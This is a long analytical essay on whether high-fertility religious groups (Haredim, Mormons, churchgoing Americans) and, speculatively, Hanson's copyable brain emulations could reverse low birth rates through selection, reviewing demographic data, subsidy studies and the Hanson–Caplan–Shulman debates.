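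Whether they are weakening now is less clear. Cahaner and Malach also report a fall from 7.5 births per woman in 2003–05 to 6.5 in 2021–23, but these are annual rates, which later marriage can lower even if women end up having as many children, and Haredim are marrying later. Weinreb (2025), in *Israel 2025*, used a national survey to follow cohorts. Haredi women aged 25 to 29 averaged 2.96 children in 2004 and 2.0 in 2024. Until 2014, women made up for a later start by having more children in their thirties. Since then the average for women in their thirties has fallen too, from 5.91 to 5.15. Weinreb projects that Haredi women now in their early thirties will end up with about 5.1 children and those in their late twenties with about 4.3.

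The survey includes few Haredim. The drop among women in their twenties is larger than the margins of error, but for women in their thirties the margins overlap, and the projection depends on those women not catching up. Regev and Miletzky's annual rate also stopped falling after 2020. The youngest mothers will probably average between four and six children over their lifetimes, a wide range for a forecast that spans generations.

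### Too few leave to stop the growth

Swan (2026), in *More young Israeli Jews are leaving the Charedim than previously thought*, reports new census-based figures from Yotzim L'Shinui, an organisation that supports people who leave. By age 30, 15.3 per cent of men and 11.9 per cent of women raised as Haredim no longer identify as Haredi. The organisation's previous estimates, from other official data, were 13.5 and 9.6 per cent, so the increase may come from better data rather than a change in behaviour. The Israel Democracy Institute found that women tend to leave later than men, so a count at 30 probably misses more women than men.

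Haredi women average 6.2 births, or about 3.1 daughters, and 88.1 per cent of those daughters stay in the community. That leaves about 2.7 Haredi daughters per woman, and any number above one is enough for the community to grow without converts. If mothers are 29 on average when their children are born, the community doubles every 20 years. This matches the 3.45 per cent annual growth that Regev and Miletzky calculate after allowing for people who leave and join.

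At this fertility, more than two-thirds of daughters would have to leave for growth to stop. If families shrank to 4.3 children and retention stayed at today's level, each woman would still have 1.9 daughters who remained in the community, and the population would double about every 31 years. Growth would end only when fertility fell to about 2.3. Exit therefore has a minor effect on the community's future compared with family size.

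Few Haredim leave the community, partly because leaving is hard. Most leavers become estranged from their families for a time or permanently, according to the Brookdale Institute, and the men usually lack the English and mathematics that employers and universities require. About two-thirds of leavers still identify as religious or traditional, Swan reports. Many of them probably join communities where fertility is lower than among Haredim but still above replacement. Most Haredim have also stayed as contact with the outside world has grown. Cahaner and Malach report that the share of Haredim who use the internet rose from 28 per cent in 2008 to 69 per cent.

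The averages hide large differences between the three main streams. Hiddush's *First-ever reliable estimate of transitions into and out of Haredi community* gives older exit rates for each, which can be combined with Regev and Miletzky's fertility rates for 2023:

| Stream | Births per woman | Share who leave | Daughters who stay, per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasidic | 7.0 | 5.4% | 3.3 |
| Litvak | 6.6 | 8.6% | 3.0 |
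| Sephardic | 5.3 | 26.4% | 2.0 |

Hasidim belong to close communities that each follow a hereditary or chosen leader, while Sephardic Haredim descend from Jews of North Africa and the Middle East. If these figures held, the Hasidic population would grow 1.7 times as much as the Sephardic one in each generation. Hanson would expect this of the more closed group. Part of the Sephardic exit rate may reflect families who only recently became strictly observant. The Jewish Press (2021) reports that at least 28 per cent of all leavers have parents who became religious themselves.

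But the streams' fertility has not stayed constant for as long as a generation. Sephardic Haredi women averaged about 7 births in the 1950s, 4.9 in the 1970s, 6.9 in 2003 and 5.3 in 2023. Each change is at least about as large as the present gap between the Sephardic and Hasidic streams.

### The sect as a club

In *Subsidized Sacrifice* (1999), the economist Eli Berman reports that 60 per cent of Haredi men aged 25 to 54 were not working in 1996 because they studied full time in a yeshiva, a religious academy. They stayed until 40 on average, although many of their families were poor, and Berman sought to explain why. Students could defer military service, but most kept studying long after the army had stopped seeking to draft them. Haredi men abroad, with the same beliefs, rarely studied full time past 25.

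In Berman's explanation, the community is a club whose members insure one another. They lend money without interest, visit the sick, find spouses for the unmarried and give heavily to charity. The club depends on its members' time, but well-paid outside work tempts them to spend it elsewhere. Strict rules about food, dress and the Sabbath limit what members can enjoy with outside earnings, so they act like a tax on outside wages. Members who break the rules risk losing the club's help.

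The club also has to keep out people who would take help without giving any. It does this by expecting men to spend years in yeshiva, which only committed men will do. Suppose a man must give up 100,000 shekels in wages to prove his commitment, and each year of study costs him 25,000. He then has to study for four years. If the state replaces half of his lost wages, each year costs him only 12,500, and the club will expect eight years. The subsidy therefore funds more study and leaves the family hardly better off.

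If the community's strict rules make outside work less rewarding for women, a mother gives up less by having another child. Subsidies should then raise fertility by more than the money alone would, because they also let the community make its rules stricter without driving members away.

To test this, Berman used the rise of Shas, a Sephardic Haredi party that organised nationally in 1984 and quickly won state money for its own schools and yeshivas. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, fertility rose from 4.57 to 6.57 children per woman among Sephardic Haredim, but by 0.71 among Ashkenazi (European) Haredim. Child allowances had become more generous for everyone, yet Muslim women's fertility fell. Berman concludes that the money Shas won caused the extra Sephardic births. The comparison rules out child allowances as the whole explanation, but Shas also brought religious schooling and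 new leaders, and either could have changed what families wanted.

Haredim in the United States receive no Israeli subsidies, but Stone (2024), in *Fertility and nuptiality of Ultra-Orthodox Jews in the United States*, finds that their fertility is also high. The ages at which married women have children suggest to Stone that they can control their births and choose large families. Israeli subsidies therefore seem to explain the long years of study better than they explain the large families.

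### What cuts in child allowances did

Israel cut its child allowances in 2003. A family with ten children received 6,500 shekels a month that year and 2,850 in 2006, according to Gelman's *Cuts in Israel’s Child Allowances, Fertility Rates and Poverty*. In *Financial Incentives and Fertility*, Cohen, Dehejia and Romanov (2013) followed more than 300,000 Israeli women from 1999 to 2005 and found that they had fewer children when the allowance for one more child was lower. The effect also appeared among older women, who have less time to have children later, so some of the births were probably forgone rather than postponed.

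In an earlier version of the study, Cohen and colleagues estimated that the average allowance raised fertility by 7.8 per cent, mostly among poorer families. They also found an effect among Haredim, whose religious principles forbid family planning. This suggests that religious norms do not fully protect a group from economic pressure.

The cuts probably explain only part of the decline since 2003. If the 7.8 per cent applied to Haredim, abolishing an average allowance would have lowered their fertility by about 0.5 children per woman, roughly half of the fall from 7.3 to 6.2. Regev and Miletzky also point to the cost of housing and to women's careers. Just over half of Haredi women had jobs in 2002, and 81 per cent do now.

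Cutting state benefits can also strengthen the ultra-Orthodox community. *Adjustments to Reduced Cash Transfers* (Mansour and Shanan, 2025) compares families on either side of a date-of-birth cutoff in the 2003 reform. Jewish families who lost benefits moved school-aged children into ultra-Orthodox schools, which provided services that ordinary state schools did not. This result fits Berman's theory, in which the insurance a religious club provides is worth more when the state offers less. A cut can therefore reduce births in Haredi families while bringing new pupils into Haredi schools, some of whom may stay in the community.

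### Whether growth can outlast the taxpayers

Berman warned in 1999 that the Haredi population was outgrowing the state's ability to support it. His projection that Haredim would make up 12.4 per cent of Israelis in 2025 was close. The financial crisis he feared has not come, partly because the government cut benefits and more Haredim went to work. Employment among Haredi men rose from about a third in 2002 to just over half by 2015. It has barely changed since, and the number of men in religious study grew by 83 per cent between 2013 and 2023.

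Pessimists expect the problem to return as the community grows. The Israel Democracy Institute projects that almost one in four Israelis will be Haredi by 2050, and that GDP could fall by 10 per cent if Haredi schooling and work do not change (Tercatin, *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*). Haredim would then be 40 per cent of those eligible for military service, but few of them serve. In 2026 the institute proposed tying child-related benefits to parents' work or civic participation, so that the state would stop funding a "high-fertility pattern". Eli Paley replies in *Israel should preserve subsidies for large families, not cut them* (The Jerusalem Post) that ageing countries would envy Israel's birth rate and that a shortage of children is the greater danger.

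Regev and Miletzky, who work at the institute Paley founded, make lower forecasts. They expect Haredim to be 18 to 23 per cent of the population in 2065, depending on fertility, rather than the 32 per cent in an older official projection. They assume that the number of other Jews will keep growing by 1.49 per cent a year, which looks too high if Weinreb is right about falling fertility among secular women. But Weinreb also expects Haredi families to be smaller than their lowest scenario assumes, so the two errors would partly cancel out.

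Current budget figures suggest that the fiscal burden of a growing Haredi population would rise slowly. NEWSru.co.il's *Опубликованы актуальные данные о положении ультраортодоксального сектора* (2026) puts the state's monthly deficit at 5,732 shekels per Haredi household and 2,735 per other Jewish household. Haredim are now about a tenth of Jewish households. If they became a quarter and nothing else changed, the average monthly deficit per Jewish household would rise from about 3,000 to 3,500 shekels. A country could probably afford that, but the estimate leaves out slower economic growth and the cost of finding soldiers elsewhere.

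The arrangement could not survive a Haredi majority, because there would be too few other taxpayers to support it. Long before then, more men would have to work or families would have to live on less. The Haredi population could still keep growing. Haredim in Tel Aviv and Petah Tikva, where Regev and Miletzky find more integration into work and education, average 3.4 and 4.4 births. Couples who want fewer children may prefer to live there, so work may not explain the lower fertility. But even if work reduced Haredi fertility everywhere to 3.4, the community would grow by half in each generation at today's retention rate.

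### Large families among other Israelis

Jewish women in Israel averaged 3.07 children in 2024, according to official figures reported in *Zahl der jüdischen Geburten steigt* (Hausen 2026). Haredim raise this average considerably, but other Jewish women still have a total fertility rate of 2.2 or 2.3, which is above replacement and well above the rates of other rich countries. They live in an open society, use the same media as Europeans and are as likely to have jobs as Haredi women. The demographer Barbara Okun notes in Sapir (2024) that secular Israeli Jews most commonly have three children.

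This is the best evidence against Hanson's view that only insular groups can keep pro-natal norms. Okun traces the norm to a mixture of nationalism, religious tradition and attachment to family. Sapir's *Faith and Fertility in Israel* cites the sociologist Kevin McQuillan, who argued that religion affects fertility most where it blends with nationalism and sets a people apart from its rivals. This theory does not easily explain why fertility among Israel's Arab citizens, whom religion and nationality also set apart, fell from 6.2 in 1973 to 2.6 in 2022.

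Other Israelis might instead have learned the norm from religious neighbours, more likely from relatives and friends who are religious but not Haredi than from Haredim. If Haredim had been the main source, their fertility and that of other Jews should have moved together, but mostly they did not. While Haredi fertility climbed to its peak in 2003, that of other Jews fell from 3 children per woman in 1971 to 2 around the turn of the century, then recovered slightly as Haredi fertility declined. Immigrants from the Soviet Union may have lowered the average for other Jews in the 1990s, which would hide some Haredi influence. But contact is also limited. According to NEWSru.co.il, only 30 per cent of Haredim report regular dealings with secular Jews, compared with 70 per cent of religious Zionists.

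Secular Israelis' unusually high fertility may be ending. In Weinreb's survey data, non-religious Jewish women aged 30 to 34 had an average of 1.42 children in 2004, 1.17 in 2019 and 0.87 in 2024. Weinreb projects that they will eventually have an average of 1.6 or 1.7, and that religious women now in their late twenties will have about 2.3. Total Jewish births can rise even while each woman has fewer children, because the number of Jewish women in their late twenties is growing, by about 14 per cent between 2025 and 2030. Jewish births in the year to June 2026 were the highest since at least 1996, according to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Jewish Births Surge in 2026, Defying Fertility Slump Across Wealthy World* (2026). If Weinreb's projection holds, secular Israelis will have families about as small as northern Europeans do, despite living among some of the most fertile communities in the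 rich world.

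## Mormons and churchgoing Americans

The Amish and the Haredim limit their members' contact with outsiders, but most religious Americans attend ordinary schools, work for ordinary employers and watch the same films as their neighbours. If such people kept having large families and their children stayed religious, births could recover much sooner than if recovery depended on a few small, closed communities.

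### Kaufmann's forecast

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, the political scientist Kaufmann (2010) argued that religious people would make up a growing share of rich societies. Once contraception let couples choose how many children to have, secular people chose to have fewer than religious people did. Kaufmann also thought that secularisation mostly removes moderate believers, who belong out of habit. Strict groups warn their members against the secular world, and more of their children stay in the faith.

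He called the strictest groups "endogenous growth sects", because they grow through their own births. His examples include the Amish, the Haredim, the Mormons and the Quiverfull movement of Protestants who reject birth control. Evangelicals and conservative Catholics have only a modest fertility advantage, but he expected it to compound over generations. He predicted that religious decline in Europe would reverse sometime between 2020 and 2070. In *Secularism, fundamentalism, or Catholicism?*, Skirbekk, Kaufmann and Goujon (2010) projected that the non-religious share of the US population would peak before 2043.

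Kaufmann also said the forecast could fail if just enough children of religious families became secular to cancel the birth advantage. Secular society would then depend on religious parents for its next generation. He called this "symbiosis" and thought it was probably too good to be true.

The Amish and the Haredim have grown as Kaufmann expected, but religion in America as a whole has declined quickly. *Latter-day Saint Trends in the United States*, a study published by Brigham Young University, reports that the share of adults with no religion rose from 16 per cent in 2007 to 28 per cent in 2024. Kaufmann had expected a rise before the peak, so this does not refute him, but it makes his date for the peak look optimistic. In 2015 the Pew Research Center projected that Christians would fall to about two-thirds of Americans by 2050. Its 2022 report, *Modeling the Future of Religion in America*,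 found that they had already done so by 2020.

Another part of the American projection is proving less accurate. Skirbekk and colleagues expected Hispanic Catholics to grow from 10 to 18 per cent of the population by 2043. Catholics of all backgrounds are now only 19 per cent of adults, and just 57 per cent of people raised Catholic still identify as Catholic, according to Catholic Review. It is too early to judge the European prediction, since the fifty years it covers have only just begun.

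### Latter-day Saint families

Mormons, members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, are about 2 per cent of American adults. They believe families stay together for ever, and they have long had more children than other Americans. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Why Is Secularization Likely to Stall in America by 2050?*, Kaufmann cites Pew figures from 2015 that put completed fertility at 3.4 children for Mormons and 2.1 for the country. Most of those children were born before the financial crisis of 2007–8, after which birth rates fell across the Western world.

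More recent figures suggest that Mormon births have fallen too. The demographer Stephen Cranney calculated that about 70 per cent of Mormon women aged 18 to 45 had a child at home in 2008 and 59 per cent in 2022, according to NPR's *Latter-day Saints are having fewer children. Church officials are taking note* (2025). *Childless Church Members and the LDS Fertility Advantage* reports a fall from about 55 to 45 per cent among other women, so the gap hardly changed. But these figures do not measure how many children each mother has, and they can also fall because women have children later.

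American birth records do not include religion, so researchers often use Utah as a rough guide to Mormon fertility. Utah's total fertility rate has fallen below replacement. Lyman Stone argued that births fell faster there in 2015–16 than almost anywhere else in the country, while Conrad Hackett of Pew thought Utah was following the national pattern.

Utah's birth rate is an imperfect guide to Mormon fertility because only half of the state's adults are Mormon. In Pew's surveys, their share fell from 55 to 50 per cent in about a decade, according to Axios (2025). If Mormon women average one child more than other Utahns, this fall would lower the state's fertility by only 0.05 children per woman. Most of the decline must therefore come from smaller families, though we cannot tell from the state's average whether Mormons, other Utahns or both were having fewer children. Birth rates fell in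 parallel in the more and less Mormon counties during the 2010s, which suggests that both groups were. The falling Mormon share also counts against Kaufmann's later forecast that the share would keep rising in Utah and Idaho, although a national survey includes few people from any one state.

Jana Riess, who studies Mormon life, suggests in Beliefnet that Mormons may be gradually adopting the habits of other Americans. The article also cites the cost of housing and childcare and the growing number of Mormon mothers with jobs. These pressures affect most American families, which would explain why Mormon births have fallen while the gap with other Americans has remained.

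### How many Mormons stay

The church now keeps a much smaller share of the people raised in it. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, 82 per cent of people raised as Mormons still identified as Mormon in the 1980s. The share fell to 76 per cent in the 1990s, 58 per cent in the 2000s and 46 per cent from 2010 onwards.

Pew's figures are higher but also fall, from 70 per cent in 2007 to 54 per cent in 2023–24, according to Religion News Service's *US Gen Zers and millennials are leaving the LDS church, data confirms*. Few Mormons take part in either survey, so any single figure could be several points off. But the difference between generations is large. In Pew's latest data, the church has kept 70 per cent of those born before 1960 and 49 per cent of those born since 1980.

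If each woman has 3.4 children, about 1.7 of them daughters, the church must keep 59 per cent of daughters to maintain its numbers without converts. At the retention rate of the 1980s, about 1.4 daughters per woman would have stayed. At 49 per cent, only 0.8 stay, and today's young mothers will probably have fewer than 3.4 children. Converts may make up some of the difference, since the church sends out many missionaries.

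Young women seem especially likely to leave. *Latter-day Saint Trends in the United States* estimates that just under 40 per cent of 18-year-old women raised in the church still identify with it, compared with just under 60 per cent of men that age. Some may come back, since about two-thirds of people who leave are open to returning, according to Deseret News (2026). Others may stay away but still have larger families than other people outside the church.

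### An advantage that can persist below replacement

Fertility has also fallen among other religious Americans. Arenberg and colleagues used the National Survey of Family Growth to compare women born in the 1940s with women born in the 1970s, classing them as religious or not by how often they attended services. Completed fertility fell by about 20 per cent in both groups. The share of Americans who called themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

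If fertility falls by the same percentage among religious and other women, religious women keep the same relative advantage. If religious women went from 2.5 children to 2.0, and other women from 2.0 to 1.6, religious women would still have 25 per cent more children but would no longer be replacing themselves. Although their share of the population could still grow, Hanson's forecast of a recovery depends on a group that also grows in number.

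Weekly churchgoers averaged 2.1 children per woman in 2019, about replacement level, according to Christianity Today, and religious women as a whole averaged 1.8 or 1.9. The national figure is now about 1.6, according to Catholic World Report's *Report projects U.S. population decline as birth rates remain low*. Kaufmann estimates that regular churchgoers have about half a child more than people who never attend.

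The Catholic Herald (2026) revives his argument that the gap between religious and secular families widens as overall fertility falls. That may have been true early in the demographic transition, when secular families were the first to limit births, but recent American figures don't show the gap widening. In the example above, it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 children, and the Mormon gap has stayed about the same since 2008.

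Republicans also have more children than Democrats. Kaufmann, quoted by the Acton Institute, argued that the growing Republican advantage in fertility "largely derives from religion". Before the 1980s, Americans with no religion were as likely to be Republicans as Democrats, but since then religious people have become much more likely than others to be Republicans. This shift could widen the gap even if nobody changed the size of their family, because churchgoers with three children who switch parties raise the average of the party they join and lower the average of the one they leave. A wider political gap is therefore weak evidence that selection favours conservative views.

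### Why leaving outweighs births

In Pew's model, the average Christian woman has 1.9 children and the average woman with no religion has 1.6. Pew also estimates that 31 per cent of people raised as Christians become non-religious between the ages of 15 and 29, while 21 per cent of people raised without a religion become Christian.

Suppose there are 1,000 women in each group, and ignore other religions. The Christian women have 950 daughters and the non-religious women have 800. Then 295 of the Christian women's daughters become non-religious, and 168 of the non-religious women's daughters become Christian. The next generation has 823 Christian women and 927 non-religious women, so there are about 100 fewer Christians even though the Christian women had 150 more daughters.

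The actual losses are larger because far more Americans grew up Christian. By 2019, about 50 million adults who were raised Christian had no religion, while fewer than 8 million who were raised without a religion had become Christian. Pew projects that Christians will be 46 per cent of the population in 2070 if people keep switching at recent rates. The projection is still 46 per cent if all religious groups are assumed to have the same fertility.

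Kaufmann reasonably replies that switching matters most in the short run and fertility in the long run. Fifty years is less than two generations. But if the rates in the example never change, the Christian share settles at about 44 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent if both groups had families of the same size. Fertility would matter more in the long run only if switching slowed.

The result looks much like Kaufmann's symbiosis, except that both groups shrink by about 13 per cent per generation. Christianity Today estimates that religious Americans have a net loss of 16 per cent per generation from people changing their minds about religion. Religious women would need to have 2.44 children each to offset this loss. At their actual birth rate, religious communities would also shrink, by about a quarter each generation.

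### A smaller but more committed core

Kaufmann expects the move away from religion to slow. As it becomes more acceptable to have no religion, people who attend out of habit leave, and those who remain are mostly true believers, whose children may be less likely to leave. He thinks this has already happened in Scandinavia and France, where the non-religious share seems to have levelled off at around half the population. On this view, selection should at first produce a shrinking church. A similar prediction follows from the "boiling-off" hypothesis about the Amish.

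Some of the Mormon evidence fits the selection argument. Around 1980, 16 per cent of people raised in the church still identified with it but attended a few times a year at most. Since 2010, only 7 per cent have. Religion News Service reports that young Mormons who stay are much more devout than other Americans their age.

But the devout group has shrunk too. About 65 per cent of people raised as Mormons attended at least monthly around 1980, compared with about 39 per cent since 2010. If only half-hearted members had left, that share would have stayed near 65 per cent. Among remaining members, the share who attend monthly has risen only from about 80 to 85 per cent. Their beliefs are not clearly becoming stricter either. The data scientist Alex Bass tentatively finds that a growing number of active members hold unorthodox views, according to KTVZ's *Active Latter-day Saints increasingly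 abandoning orthodox views*.

The overall retention rate can't show whether devout parents keep more of their children in the church than other parents do. If they do, retention should rise as they become a larger share of parents. Mormon retention has fallen, but leaving also became more acceptable over the same decades, which could have hidden this effect.

A better test would follow the children of devout parents separately. If a core is forming that can grow, most of those children should stay devout, and the share who stay should hold steady or rise from one cohort to the next. The women who stay should also average more than one daughter who remains devout. If the group is simply declining, the children of devout parents should also leave at rising rates, and those who stay should have smaller families than their parents did.

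*Latter-day Saint Trends in the United States* describes a study of 709 young Mormons, 13 per cent of whom stopped identifying with the church between 2020 and 2024. An estimated 28 per cent of those who strongly agreed that the church should accept same-sex marriage left, compared with 5 per cent of those who strongly disagreed. Young people who rarely or never felt God's presence were also much more likely to leave. Those who stay therefore differ from those who leave in faith and social views, which affects family size only to the extent that these traits go with wanting children. The same project has followed some participants since 2016, when they were 12 to 14, and they will not reach the end of their childbearing years until the late 2040s.

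## Brain emulations that reproduce by copying

The Amish, the Haredim and the Mormons have to bring up their children, who may then leave or have smaller families than their parents. A mind that ran on a computer could reproduce by making a finished copy of itself. Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that such copying would make natural selection a powerful influence on human values again.

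In the essay, Hanson suggested that Europe's shrinking populations were a temporary result of rapid change, and that small groups with very large families might eventually take over. His example was the Hutterites, though their families were already shrinking. He thought that selection among ordinary humans was too slow to keep up with a changing world, but that copying would let selection catch up.

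He later expanded the essay into *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls a brain emulation an "em" and all the copies descended from one scanned human a "clan."

### Why wages fall

The essay's main example is a contract lawyer who has become a brain emulation and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends partly on what it could earn. The copy could borrow the money to buy the computer it runs on and repay the loan from its wages.

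Suppose contract lawyers earn $50,000 a year and the computer needed to run one brain emulation, or "em", costs $1,000 a year. One em agrees to be copied as long as each copy can earn $20,000, while another agrees as long as each can earn $2,000. Both multiply at first, and the extra lawyers push wages down. At $20,000 the first em stops, but the second continues until the wage is close to $2,000. By then most contract lawyers are copies of the second em, and human lawyers can't live on the pay. Hanson argues that a few such ems would be enough to cause this, provided they did not conspire to keep wages up.

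He told Gizmodo that the wage for each kind of job would fall to:

hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete

If 10,000 copies of a lawyer share training that cost $1 million, the training adds only $100 to the cost of each copy. *The Age of Em* estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the hardware cost once ems made from 1,000 humans were competing for jobs. Most wages would then go to the thousand most productive clans.

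Factories could produce computers for new workers as quickly as they produce other machines, so the economy could grow much faster than it does today. Hanson estimates that it would double every few weeks, and he uses one month as a working figure. He bases the estimate on how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods and on how much growth sped up after farming and industry arrived. The era might last only a year or two, but a typical em would run at a thousand times human speed and experience it as one or two thousand years.

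### How copying changes selection

An em copy starts with all of its original's memories, skills and opinions, so the heritability of these traits in the breeder's equation is close to 1, compared with the 0.3 that Collins and Page used for human fertility. If employers copy only the ems who are most willing to work for low pay, the next generation begins with all of that willingness.

Copies also have no childhood, so they skip the years in which young Amish or Mormons decide whether to stay in their communities, and they can start work immediately. The time between generations therefore depends on how fast someone can pay for and build another computer.

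Suppose one type of em doubles in number every month and another grows 10 per cent more slowly, doubling 0.9 times a month. After two years the first has doubled 24 times and the second 21.6 times. If they began in equal numbers, the first type outnumbers the second by a factor of 2^2.4, or 5.3. A human group whose families were 10 per cent larger than its neighbours' would need between 17 and 18 generations to gain as much, or about 525 years at 30 years a generation, even if every child kept the parents' family size.

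The difference comes entirely from the length of a generation. The faster type of em gains only about 7 per cent on the slower one with each doubling, less than the human group gains in a generation.

Bryan Caplan, in a review at Econlib (2016), calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, regulation and scarce natural resources to prevent it. Hanson replied, as quoted in Caplan's second Econlib post (2016), that similar obstacles delayed farming and industry without stopping them. Caplan responds that an economy that doubles every month must overcome an accelerating series of obstacles. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present rate of growth. At twice the present rate, the economy would double about every seven or eight years, and growing by the same factor of 5.3 would take about 180 years.

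Selection among ems can occur even without economic growth. An employer could delete one type of worker and run copies of another on the same computers the next day. A small difference in productivity could determine which type survived, even if the total number of ems stayed the same.

Ems that run at a thousand times human speed could also undergo much cultural change in two calendar years, so selection among them would not necessarily outpace changes in norms. The ability to save a mind may matter more than speed. The Hutterites cannot bring back the couples of 1950, but if an em clan's members gradually lost interest in hard work, an employer could go back to an earlier saved version.

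Selection might also slow down once copies of the most suitable people have filled the available jobs. Copying does not mix two parents' traits as sexual reproduction does, so at first employers can only choose among the people who were scanned. Hanson expects later change to depend mostly on how values drift with age and adapt to extreme circumstances. He suggests that ems in a clan of a million might try hard to differ from one another, as identical twins who live together do. That would give selection new variation to act on.

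### Wanting copies, accepting them and being chosen

Bill Woolsey, a reader of Econlib, asked why anyone would want as many ems as possible. In Malthus's theory, sexual desire makes the population grow until wages fall to subsistence. Ems are not created as a side effect of something pleasant. In Hanson's scenario, they multiply mainly because someone profits from each additional worker.

Three distinct traits can each increase an em's numbers. An em might want more copies of itself to exist, as some people want a large family. It might merely accept being copied when someone else proposes it, along with the hard work and low pay that follow. Or employers and investors might choose it because it does the job well and will repay a loan.

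Selection would most directly favour traits that get a person chosen for copying, because someone has to pay for the computer each copy needs. Investors would look for capable people with what Hanson calls "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay. If only a few human lawyers were willing to live as emulations, investors could make a million copies of one of them and ignore the rest.

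An em that refused every offer to be copied would have no copies unless someone forced it. But a willing em might still have none if other willing ems did better work.

A strong wish for copies could even be a disadvantage. Hanson expects ems that are too shy about copying to lose out. He also expects that ems that "go wild in copying" because they like the idea of having many copies will become more numerous for a while and then fall behind.

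Two hypothetical clans start with $1 million each. Running a copy costs $1,000 a year, and each clan can find 200 jobs that pay $1,100. The eager clan runs 1,000 copies, most of them without work, and ends the year with $220,000. The cautious clan runs only the 200 copies that have jobs and ends the year with $1,020,000, even if it earns nothing on its savings. The eager clan was five times as large during the year, but it can then afford less than a quarter as many copies as its rival.

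Hanson expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour clans that earn the highest long-term return on their spending, including spending on copies, training, and any leisure that makes them more productive. A moderate wish for copies could still help, since an em that values company might agree to be copied at a slightly lower wage. This wish would matter more for ems with savings, who could pay for copies themselves. But once wages had fallen close to the cost of hardware, few ems could afford many copies without an investor.

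Hanson compares ems who prefer many poor copies to one rich copy with parents who give up a comfortable life to have children. The comparison is reasonable for an em that pays for its own copies because it wants them to exist, but much weaker for one that merely accepts an employer's offer to copy it. In the second case, population size depends mainly on the demand for labour, and the ems need little interest in reproducing.

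*The Age of Em* predicts that em children would be rare and that ems might lose some of their inclination to be parents. Hanson thinks the desire for children may be the hardest human value to change, but he expects children to be a poor investment in a world that can copy trained adults. At one doubling a month, the population could grow a millionfold in 20 months even if hardly any ems were parents. The scenario therefore supports Hanson's claim that selection would end low reproduction, but not the idea that selection would restore pro-natal values.

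### Farmers' values without large families

Hanson does expect other traditional values to return. In *The Age of Em*, ems value honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work more than people in rich countries do today, and care less about leisure, travel and variety. Their attitudes to sex, which they do not need for reproduction, stay closer to those of foragers.

One of his reasons reverses the dreamtime argument. If wealth freed people from the pressures that made them live like farmers, poverty should bring those pressures back. He also suggests on Overcoming Bias that the religion, stoicism and self-sacrifice that got foragers to accept farm life might get ems to accept even stranger lives. For example, he suggests that a religious em might be more willing to be deleted when a better version of itself became available.

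A reader doubted this last point, since believers might worry about eternal damnation. Caplan questions the link between poverty and conservatism, arguing at Econlib that rich people and societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replies that he specified which kind of conservatism he meant and cited studies that compare whole nations.

Em poverty would also differ from farmers' poverty. Ems would earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, but they would not feel hunger or cold and could spend their free time in luxurious virtual worlds. It is hard to say whether this kind of poverty would revive the old pressures. The fear of losing their hardware might affect ems as the fear of a bad harvest affected farmers, or comfort might weaken the effect.

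Hanson has another reason, which could hold even if poverty had no effect on values. He thinks productive people today are more likely to be married and religious, so copying the most productive people would make these traits more common for as long as they remained linked to productivity. Among the Amish and the Haredim, religious faith and large families spread together because the same parents pass on both, but employers could copy a devout worker for diligence alone, whatever the worker felt about children.

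### Copies that die for their clan

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour clans whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the clan's shared aims. He calls such groups superorganisms, by analogy with social insects.

The advantage comes from being able to delete workers freely. A clan could save a worker's mind at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. No copy would work while tired or use computer time for sleep. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over for tasks shorter than about an hour. A clan could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the others. Ems that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

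If wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let a self-sacrificing clan outbid others for computers. Shulman also thinks some people already hold beliefs that would make such sacrifice acceptable to them. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. An em with that view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a day, as long as another copy carried on. Others might accept deletion the way soldiers accept the risk of dying for their country.

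Training could spread this attitude further. If an em makes two copies and cares equally about both, it will want each to care as much about the other as about itself. Even an em that began by caring only about its own future would then have a reason to make its descendants less selfish.

*The Age of Em* also predicts that most ems would be temporary copies that end after a short task. Like worker bees, they would help their lineage grow without reproducing themselves, so such a clan could grow very quickly even though most of its members left no descendants. Selection would favour ems that made good temporary workers, even if none of them wanted to be copied again.

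It might even favour restraint in copying. Suppose a clan develops a valuable skill that no other clan has. With 1,000 copies, each earns $5,000 more than it costs, for a total profit of $5 million. With 100,000 copies, competition among them cuts the profit per copy to $10 and the total to $1 million. Shulman argues that a clan with shared values could limit its copying and keep the larger profit, which it could spend on developing further skills. Hanson likewise suggests that some clans might decide centrally how many copies to make.

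A clan that limits its own copying is an exception to the prediction that copying continues until wages approach the cost of hardware. Hanson's wage forecast assumes that ems "have not organized to avoid competing with each other" (quoted by Econlib). A clan can avoid competing with itself, but it can't stop a second clan from learning the same job, so the restraint keeps wages up only as long as the skill remains rare.

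Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias) that ordinary contracts and property rights would provide most of the same gains more cheaply. Each copy could agree, before it is created, to end when it can no longer pay for its computer. This would require some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than complete devotion to the clan would. He also thinks that constantly returning to one saved mind would slow innovation, because copies doing different jobs learn different things and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn.

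Both accounts require ems to accept deletion, but they differ over whether ems would do so out of loyalty or as part of a bargain. Loyalty would probably be worth more where contracts were hard to enforce, for example in a war or when thieves could steal a copy. For routine office work, the cheaper bargain Hanson describes seems sufficient.

### Workers who cannot refuse

Caplan thinks Hanson portrays ems as too much like ordinary people. He argues that if employers could choose a few people out of billions, they would copy the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Normal human behaviour would then be a poor guide to em society. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson also expects ems to be unusually able and devoted to their work, so the dispute is partly about how much they would differ from other people.

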